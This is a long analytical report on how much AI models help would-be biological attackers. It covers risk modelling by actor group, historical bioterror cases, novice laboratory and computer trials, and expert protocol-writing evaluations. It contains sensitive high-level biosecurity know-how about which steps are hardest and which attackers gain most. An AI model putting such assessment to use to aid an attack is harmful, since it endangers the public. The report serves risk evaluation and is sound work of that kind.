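The same multiplication, done group by group, shows who is responsible for the risk:

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, without and with AI | 0.045 and 0.045 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 2 and 4 |
| Chance that an attempt ends in a release, without and with AI | 13% and 26% | 0.26% and 2.9% | 0.013% and 0.26% |
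| Share of the risk without AI | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of the risk with AI | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Share of the increase | 12% | 67% | 21% |

If the attempt rates hold for everyone in each group, PhDs make fewer than 2% of the attempts today but account for about three-quarters of the risk. This is another form of Sandberg and Nelson's result that weak actors make most of the attempts but strong actors account for most of the successes. With AI help, STEM graduates become the larger source of risk. They gain 2.6 percentage points per attempt, compared with 13 for PhDs, but they make far more attempts.

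Part of the shift comes from the assumption that AI encourages more people to try. Without that assumption, the yearly risk with AI would be 0.68%, and PhDs would account for 34% of that risk. STEM graduates would still contribute 59% of the increase. Righetti finds that ability and willingness strongly reinforce each other. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

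Uplift to experts still matters. If an AI model doubled the PhDs' laboratory success and helped nobody else, the yearly risk would rise from about 0.15% to 0.27%, but a trial with novices would find no uplift. A model that helped only STEM graduates would have to raise their success rate from 1% to about 4.75% to increase the risk by the same amount, assuming the number who try stayed the same.

### What could change the ranking

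The PhDs' share of the risk depends heavily on how much more likely they are to attempt an attack. Righetti puts their rate at ten times that of STEM graduates. If all three groups were equally likely to try, PhDs would account for 20% of the risk today and 2% with AI. If PhDs were a hundred times as likely as STEM graduates, with the others' rate cut in proportion, they would account for 97% of the risk today and 72% with AI, and for most of the increase.

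The larger ratio is plausible. In a separate survey that Righetti draws on, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) thought PhDs were orders of magnitude more likely to try than the others. Righetti treats those answers as an upper bound, because some seemed unreasonably high and may have come from people who misread the question. There is reason to expect some gap, because trained biologists are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, which makes trying more attractive.

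The value of O matters less. Righetti argues that people who succeed at the laboratory work are unusually capable and should do better at the rest too. The text therefore raises O for people without PhDs to 50%, although the tables use 26%. With 50%, the PhDs' share is 63% today and 12% with AI.

Damage per attack could matter more. Righetti assumes that every group has the same chance of starting an epidemic and the same expected death toll, but the median reviewer expected that chance to differ between groups. If the expected damage from a PhD's release were about four times that from anyone else's, PhDs would cause half of the harm even with AI. In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Righetti assumes that all three groups use the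 deadlier virus, although in practice only the most skilled might be able to.

How long attackers persist may be a better way to sort them than education. The median respondent in the survey gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti combines those answers with how long attackers would keep going, and finds that STEM graduates who work for at least a year account for 63% of the group's expected successes, although few would last that long.

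Today's danger from that group therefore comes mostly from its most persistent members. Righetti concludes from this that to raise the group's overall success rate by much, AI would have to help not only them but also the larger number who give up after three to six months.

Righetti assumes that all three groups are equally persistent, but acknowledges that PhDs who expect to succeed might try for longer. If they do, the estimate of their share today is too low.

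### How much weight the estimate can bear

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. The panel's median estimates were a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic without AI and 0.6% with it, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and about 1%. The experts alone gave 0.2% and 0.6%. They expected AI to increase the number of capable people about fivefold, whereas Righetti expected elevenfold.

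The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and could have anchored on it. They also disagreed with one another, sometimes so much that two reviewers' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. Righetti's own 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% a year, which is the same as the central estimate without AI, to nearly 13%.

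The ranking of the groups is probably more reliable than the totals, because an error in the chance of an epidemic or in the death toll affects all the groups alike. The ranking still depends heavily on the relative attempt rates, since an error in those affects some groups more than others.

### Why the model covers only lone attackers

One of Righetti's two reasons for the narrow scope is the scale of harm. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Reaching 1,000 expected deaths with agents that don't spread from person to person would take more than ten attacks a year, each killing more than 100 people. A very large release of anthrax could do as much harm as an epidemic, but it would probably take a group with considerable resources.

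The other reason is that AI can most increase the chance of success for people who have little chance of succeeding today. Righetti cites a panel of 12 experts that put the chance of success at up to 5% for novices, 40–50% for somewhat capable groups and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. Actors who already have a 50% chance can at most double it.

That reasoning doesn't fit well with the model, in which most PhDs would fail today and so have a lot to gain. The panel's figure for groups is also a judgment about what groups could do, and the best-documented group that tried did much worse than that figure.

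Righetti says that groups and states need separate analysis, so leaving them out doesn't show that they matter less. There is no estimate for them here comparable to those for the three groups of individuals. The 61% share for STEM graduates is a share of the risk from lone attackers who start epidemics, so it only partly addresses the complaint by Hersman and Nelson (a co-author of the 2020 chain model) that the field pays too little attention to organised attackers.

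### The historical record

*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, counts only two known efforts by non-state actors to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax. They were Aum Shinrikyo's programme in the 1990s and the anthrax letters of 2001.

Aum was a strong actor by ordinary measures. Estimates that Righetti cites put its wealth at between $500 million and $2 billion and its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, compared with $30 million for South Africa's state bioweapons programme and $80 million for Iraq's. It also had a trained virologist, but it failed with biological agents, probably because it lacked practical know-how, and turned to the nerve gas sarin. This is what we would expect if one step in the chain is very hard. Righetti's model would leave out any uplift to such a group, because Aum had too many people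 working on its weapons to count as a lone attacker.

The anthrax letters killed five people and injured 17. According to War on the Rocks, a website on security affairs, the FBI identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a PhD and a senior researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute. Ivins had years of experience and full access to the institute's collection of lethal agents. An insider like him has fewer steps to complete than an outsider with the same degree, because the job supplies the materials, equipment and practice. AI would have given him little extra help. Insiders are dangerous because of their access, which an uplift study holds fixed.

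In 1984 members of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making hundreds of people ill but killing no one. The attack took far fewer steps than starting an epidemic would, and people far less capable than Aum managed it. This fits Sandberg and Nelson's claim that weaker actors account for more of the risk as the number of steps falls, though simpler attacks are also usually less deadly.

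States have gone furthest in developing and using biological weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes a Soviet programme that engineered agents not found in nature, and work by Canada, Britain and the United States on how agents travel through the air. Germany targeted animals in the First World War, and Japan caused a plague epidemic in China in the Second. Ranked by ability alone, states come first. Their restraint since then mostly reflects their intent, which could change in a war or if the treaty against biological weapons broke down. Neither risk model helps much with that, because a state's decision to attack is not a technical step that gets easier with power.

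Larger databases include many minor incidents and don't clearly show that stronger attackers succeed more often. One that Righetti uses lists 130 attempts by terrorists to obtain biological agents, of which 26 succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts, which leaves 16 successes in 82 attempts for everyone else, or about a fifth in both cases. If an attacker's strength mattered as much as the chain model assumes, groups should have done better. But obtaining an agent is only one step, groups may have tried for agents that are harder to obtain, and successful attempts are more likely to become known.

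### What so few cases can show

The number of cases depends on what qualifies as one. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* cites a database with 107 bioterrorist incidents as of 2017, whereas Steph Batalis counted fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. NTI's narrower category contains two.

Trained people were behind both cases, but this is thin evidence that skilled attackers matter most. If only 22% of such efforts involved trained scientists, two cases out of two would still involve them about one time in twenty. Even a complete record of past perpetrators would come from a world in which nobody had AI help, so it could not show who gains from that help.

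The absence of any epidemic caused by terrorists is similarly weak evidence for or against Righetti's totals. If the yearly chance were 0.15%, there would be a 93% chance of seeing none in 50 years. At 1% a year, the chance would still be about 60%. Fifty years without one is strong evidence only against rates above roughly 6% a year, and even then only if the rate stayed constant while the technology changed.

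Known plots provide only a little evidence about intent. Righetti draws on a search that found about two STEM graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could have made one. That works out to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Righetti settled on 0.03 after also considering rarer and more common kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, which suggested a rate closer to 0.1.

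Public records probably miss many plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some specialists believed the true number was more than ten a year. If the records miss amateurs and trained scientists at different rates, they also give the wrong ratio between the two groups. Government agencies are better placed than outside researchers to correct that ratio because they know of cases that never became public.

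## What trials with novices found

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether novices could use such answers to do laboratory work. Researchers have since found that AI gives novices a large uplift on computer tasks and a small, uncertain one in the laboratory.

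### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and 76 to the control arm. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

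Both arms could use search engines, YouTube, scientific papers and textbooks. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask another person for help. The researchers blocked AI tools in the control arm. The AI arm could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the random assignment.

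Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. They also did a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and a task in measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the results did not know which arm a sample came from.

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. One or two lucky participants could have swung it, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. The rates for the separate tasks are more informative, because more people succeeded at some of them:

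| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in growing cells. Across all participants, the success rate was almost 14 percentage points higher with AI, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so chance may explain part of these gains.

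After seeing how few people had completed the harder tasks, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. AI probably helped the average novice somewhat in mid-2025, but it is unlikely to have tripled their success rate.

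Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm got as far as each step except the last step of DNA assembly. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so one early lead can show up at every later step. A separate analysis gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Partial progress is not harmful in itself, but people who had got further by the end of the eight weeks might have finished with more time.

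### Which novices gained

The estimate of 1.42 is an average across novices. The statistical model behind it allows people to differ in skill and tasks to differ in how much AI helps, but it doesn't allow AI to help some people more than others. The estimate's upper limit of 2.62 therefore doesn't apply to the novice who gained most.

Hong and colleagues looked for groups that gained more, but only in the cell-growing task. In total, 95 people succeeded at that task, compared with 26 at assembling DNA, 23 at producing a virus and 13 at measuring RNA. Dividing those smaller numbers by arm and then by experience would have left very few successes in each group to compare.

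In the cell-growing task, they tested whether AI's effect on the odds of success was stronger or weaker for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a trait:

| Trait | Relative strength of AI's effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 |
| Earlier experience with AI | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 |

A value below 1 means that people with more of the trait gained less from AI. All three intervals include 1, so Hong and colleagues found no trait that clearly changed the effect. People with higher reasoning scores succeeded more often, but AI did not clearly widen or narrow that gap.

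At face value, the estimate for biology experience counts slightly against the idea that trained people gain first, but the result doesn't extend to biologists. Participants averaged about 5 points on a 30-point scale of experience, with a standard deviation also of about 5, so the test compares near-beginners with people who had done a little more.

The trial's results can't be generalized to the public either, because its novices were typically bright science students. Most were undergraduates, about half came from biological fields, and those who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

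Within the AI arm, neither how much participants used the models nor how many images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people skilled with AI gain most, because participants chose how much to use the models, and someone might send many messages either because the models were helping or because nothing was working.

Growing cells is also a poor task for finding very large gains. More than half of the control arm succeeded, so AI could not have doubled the success rate. The harder tasks left room for large gains but had too few successes to study.

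Success appears to have been concentrated in a few people. In the control arm, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, fewer than two people would be expected to manage both, but at least five did. In the AI arm, at least four managed both, when about two would be expected. Some novices were evidently much more able or determined than others, or spent their time better, so even among beginners the average is a poor description of the people who finish.

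The trial provides less evidence about persistence. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but they had at most 156 hours, or about four working weeks. In Righetti's model, most of STEM graduates' expected successes come from those who keep going for at least a year. The trial's closest test of persistent people is the comparison among those who attended at least 35 sessions. Their gain from AI in growing cells was 17 percentage points instead of 14, but the count for all three core tasks was still four against five. Attending paid sessions also takes much less persistence than working alone for a year on something that keeps failing.

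### Why so many people with AI failed

Assembling DNA was the only task at which the AI arm did worse. It was also the task that depended most on the models' accuracy, because participants had to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right pieces before doing any work by hand. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

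Over the trial, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups said YouTube was more useful than any single AI model.

Rodriguez and colleagues later worked out where the AI arm's attempts at this task had failed:

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 |
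| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 12 succeeded and 48 failed. Of those who failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and only 17 had a workable one. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which made nearly all the failures seem due to a lack of practical skill in the lab. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

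This changes the likely success rate for the hands-on work from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). The higher figure is an upper limit, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. Better advice could therefore have turned the AI arm's slight deficit at this task into a success rate up to about 1.75 times the control arm's.

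These counts cover only the AI arm. Planning errors were common among people with AI, but the counts don't show whether the control arm, which used web search, made more or fewer.

A trained molecular biologist would have rejected many of the bad plans in the reanalysis, but could also have planned this step without AI and would have gained little from good advice about it. The errors therefore don't show that experts gain more from AI than novices do.

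Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, which matters more for novices because they could not catch them. The researchers suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. They base this prediction about people on evidence about models' answers, and only a new laboratory trial can confirm it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, another recent trial by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), concerns hacking and doesn't settle the matter for biology.

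### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some people thought the trial confirmed that novices' lack of tacit knowledge still protects the public. Others thought the models had not been good enough. The reanalysis supports the second view for DNA assembly, because so many attempts failed at the planning stage.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in how long they take to learn. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure or recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment of this last kind is a real barrier for novices, but they think the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

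Their evidence that basic skills are easy to learn is that many people have them. American universities award more than 130,000 biology degrees a year, and about 7,500 students, some of them still at school, enter an annual competition in engineering living organisms. But most of those people had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so their numbers show that the skills can be taught, but not that someone can learn them alone.

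The control arm of the laboratory trial is a better test, because its members had neither AI nor a teacher. More than half learned to keep human cells growing, which supports Jia and colleagues, since this takes sterile technique and an ability to recognize healthy cells that people usually learn from a mentor. Yet fewer than one in five assembled the DNA, about one in eight produced the virus, and only 6.6% did everything, even though the laboratory was already set up and the virus was relatively simple to make. A long sequence of steps may remain hard to complete even when the individual skills are quick to learn.

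Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons, despite its money and trained virologist, is some evidence against the view that basic skills are enough. Jia and colleagues could reply that the cult lacked judgment about unfamiliar problems rather than manual skill. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

If attackers mainly lack expert judgment, AI that can diagnose unusual failures may help most those who already have the manual skills. If basic skills are enough, the extra benefit to skilled people is smaller, and the much larger number of novices matters more. The trial can't show which is true, because it had no trained participants and its tasks stopped well short of an attack.

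### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that involved no manual work, ranging from multiple-choice questions to coding and design problems. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Ten participants with no science background answered questions over two months, with AI for some tasks and without it for others. Another 47 had a science background and could program. Most of them did a single coding or design task, either with or without AI.

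The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it on a test of virology troubleshooting, and 41% with AI and 10% without it on a test about human pathogens.

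AI made no clear difference on one long design problem, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Both groups had the paper the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the key source. If so, some of the uplift elsewhere came from AI helping novices find information, not reason about it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

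Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They scored 28% to the experts' 22% in virology troubleshooting, but 25% to the experts' 33% on a test of molecular biology. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. More importantly, the study didn't test experts with AI. It shows that AI can lift a novice past an unaided expert on a written test, but not whether the expert would have gained more or less from the same help.

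On most of the tests, the best model alone did even better than novices with AI. One model scored 49% in molecular biology, almost twice the score of novices with AI. The main exception was *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, some participants had found those exact questions online, so the novices' higher score may not have come from using the models well.

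Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which complicates the argument that expertise is needed to use AI well. When a model is right more often than its user, overruling it will usually make the result worse. In the DNA task, by contrast, the models' advice was often wrong and participants needed to question it. Both results fit the idea that an expert's advantage shrinks as models improve, though experts might keep their advantage by using models for harder problems than novices would attempt.

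*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares the two studies and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital than for physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, but neither study tested that.

The contrast between digital and physical work isn't the whole explanation either, since choosing DNA pieces was digital and people with AI often got it wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave participants complete written questions to pass on to a model, whereas people in the laboratory first had to work out what to ask. A well-defined test leaves out this problem, which a persistent attacker would face at every stage.

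### Second attempts

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gives limited evidence about people who keep trying. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished the three-day task on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and chemical tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

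With five people in each arm, these differences are not evidence of an effect. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. But the narrowing gap raises the question of whether AI helps persistent people less, because repeated attempts can replace some of its help.

Whether they do depends on the difficulty of the task. If AI raises the chance of success on each attempt from 20% to 60%, and attempts are independent, the uplift is 40 percentage points for someone who tries once but only 11 for someone who tries ten times, because most people would succeed by then even without AI. If AI instead raises the chance from 1% to 3%, someone who tries once gains two points, while someone who tries 50 times gains 39, going from 39% to 78%. AI mainly saves a persistent person time on an easy task, as it seems to have done for people growing cells in the larger trial. But on a very hard task, help too small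 for a short trial to detect could matter a great deal to someone who keeps trying.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest tying the size of a study to the attacker's persistence. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they would put at least 100 people in the AI arm to have a chance of seeing successes that happen about 1% of the time. But one attacker who tries 100 times differs from 100 volunteers who each try once or twice, because the attacker learns from earlier failures and can ask the model better questions each time.

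### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of the eight-week trial before seeing it. Their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but knowing the laboratory work well evidently didn't help people predict how beginners would do at it.

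The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So most of them did not treat a null result among novices as strong evidence about the overall risk.

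They expected a large positive result to matter more. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Both estimates are consistent with roughly a third of the original 0.3% rising in proportion to novices' success while the rest stays the same. The rest could include laboratory accidents and attacks by people who already have the skills.

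That is only one reading of the medians, because a forecaster might also take a large effect on novices as a sign that AI had become more useful to experts. But it suggests that these forecasters saw novice uplift as a partial measure of the danger. They also expected little novice uplift soon. Even after seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures had begun with a bad plan.

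## What is known about AI help to skilled users and real attackers

Researchers have tested trained people less often than novices and in smaller groups. Nearly all of these trials end with a written plan rather than a laboratory result. Recent models help biologists with PhDs write better plans, though the largest gains in written plans may go to trained scientists working outside their specialty rather than to leading specialists. Most of the evidence about real attackers comes from hacking, where AI has helped both lone criminals and state intelligence services.

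### Early trials with experts

OpenAI's 2024 study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, is one of the few to have compared people with two levels of training. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about the stages of a biological attack, some with GPT-4 and the internet and others with the internet alone. Access to GPT-4 raised mean accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

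The experts' gain in accuracy was three and a half times the students', but chance could easily explain the gap. If half of each group had GPT-4 and individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, a gap at least this large would appear more than 40% of the time even if the model helped both groups equally.

RAND's study from the same year, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest), had people plan attacks in teams of three. In the main comparison, 36 people produced 12 plans. Teams with one of the two models scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other slightly higher. The models also hindered teams by refusing some requests. Twelve plans are too few to show whether skilled people gained more, and neither study is much evidence about the models of 2026.

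Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, described a small test in his 2025 paper *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*. Biologists with graduate training tried to predict the consequences of a biological danger that nobody had yet made public. Ten who used Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 28 on average, and two who used only web search scored 43. That comparison is very weak evidence because the control group had only two people. But when a scientist who already understood the danger questioned the same model, its answers scored 80.

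Trained biologists had therefore failed to get reasoning that a better-informed person could get from the model. This fits the argument that experts benefit first because they know what to ask. But it isn't evidence of uplift to the better-informed person, who already knew the answer. Esvelt expected later models to reveal such dangers to experts who did not already know of them, and eventually to unskilled users.

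### Biologists with PhDs and a written protocol

Anthropic has since found larger gains in a series of trials, which it reports in system cards, the documents that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level training to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Graders scored each protocol and counted how many of 18 possible errors it contained, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

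Ten people had Opus 4.5 and 11 had only the internet. The average score was 1.97 times as high with the model. Anthropic later ran a similar trial with Claude Mythos Preview and reported average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it. The results for four models are below, with the control scores for the first three calculated from the ratios that Anthropic published.

| Model | Average score with the model | Average score with internet only | Ratio | Average fatal errors with the model |
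|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 31% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 64% | 37% | 1.73 | 4.3 |

The lower ratio for Mythos Preview probably doesn't mean that it was less helpful than Opus 4.5. The control arm in its trial had only six people, and participants had three days instead of four. Those who used Mythos Preview also made fewer fatal errors than those who used Opus 4.5.

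With the internet alone, people with PhDs earned only about a third of the available points, which suggests that experts still have plenty of room to improve. But these people had no background in biological weapons or defence, so their scores don't show how much a leading specialist could improve.

The average score rose with Mythos Preview, but all 12 protocols written with it would still have failed. The best had two fatal errors, and 10 had at least four. Someone who kept revising for months might have removed these errors.

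Mythos Preview also reduced the average number of fatal errors by about a third compared with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but did not improve the best result. People using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 fatal errors on average and those using Mythos Preview made 4.3, while the best protocol in each group had two. The groups had only 10 and 12 people, so this is weak evidence of what the most capable users could do, but a study that reported only averages would not have shown that the best results were the same.

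Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human partner. They averaged four fatal errors, about the same as the protocols that biologists wrote with its help, so the biologists' expertise seems to have added little on this task. A novice who handed the whole job to the model might have done about as well, and would have gained more than the biologists because a novice could do less without help. But the task suited the model unusually well, since it was clearly defined and a published method already existed.

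Expertise mattered more in open-ended work. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Most produced a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps. Ten biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had up to 16 hours for a similar exercise, and graders judged that none of their plans was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed.

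The specialists got further, but this doesn't show that the model helped them more. Anthropic assumes that experts can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without AI, so it put more weight on their ratings of the model's help. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Several specialists independently concluded that the model helps users most in the areas they know least about. One of them cautioned that people may also be worse at noticing its errors outside their own field.

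### Specialists and generalists with the same model

Two later exercises directly compared specialists with other trained biologists. In the one for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using AI. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and three included a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

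With so few pairs, this could be luck. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The specialists' remaining advantage was in details, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not pointed out.

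No pair worked without AI in either exercise, so neither measured uplift. But if the specialists would have done much better than the generalists without the model, a near tie with it implies that the generalists gained more. The graders of the first exercise estimated that plans of this quality would normally take 40 to 95 working days. In the second, seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Both findings are opinions, and the participants knew they were testing an AI product. Every biologist also had a partner who was good with AI, so the near tie might disappear if generalists worked alone.

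Specialists can get better work out of a model than less skilled users do and still gain less from it, because they already do better without it. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model performed better for users who had more scientific expertise and knew how to draw out its abilities. Tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest one reason. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. The errors included quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses.

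Anthropic has also begun to test teams, which is relevant to the complaint that developers focus too much on lone attackers. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a heavy user of AI, used Mythos 5 to develop catastrophic scenarios. Anthropic reports that the teams felt moderate to high uplift at most stages, but that every plan had critical gaps. No teams worked without AI, so the exercise can't show whether a group gains more from it than an individual does.

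### No laboratory trial with experts

No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists doing laboratory work with and without AI, so the written trials cover only part of what an attacker would need. Anthropic accepts that experts would find even a perfect protocol for its virus task difficult to carry out. It also did not test in a laboratory whether the designs that people produced with Mythos 5 would work.

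In an earlier pilot in 2024, Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory tasks. Some could use a version of Claude, and others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, so the tasks left little room for AI to help.

The lack of a laboratory trial matters because the same improvement in planning can raise a trained person's chance of success much more than a novice's. In a hypothetical example, AI raises the chance of having a workable plan from 20% to 60% for both a biologist and a novice. If the biologist can carry out a workable plan half the time and the novice 5% of the time, the biologist's chance of success rises by 20 percentage points and the novice's by two. Even if the biologist would have had a workable plan 80% of the time without AI, perfect advice would still raise the biologist's chance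 of success by ten points.

The example assumes that AI helps only with planning. A model that could watch people work and correct their technique might help the novice more than the biologist, whose technique is already good. Nobody has published data that would show which of them gains more.

The difference between the PhDs' gains on paper and the novices' lack of a clear gain in the laboratory may come entirely from the kind of work, since novices also gained a great deal on computer tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that experts benefit first.

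### Scientists using AI for dual-use research

Some evidence about skilled users comes from outside trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses, including work that could make them spread more easily or cause more severe disease, and two involved toxins. Several of the scientists had state funding or links to state or military institutes. They used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, often hiding their identity or location.

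Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want the best American models for dual-use work. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, or present the cases as a sign that an AI-assisted biological attack is close.

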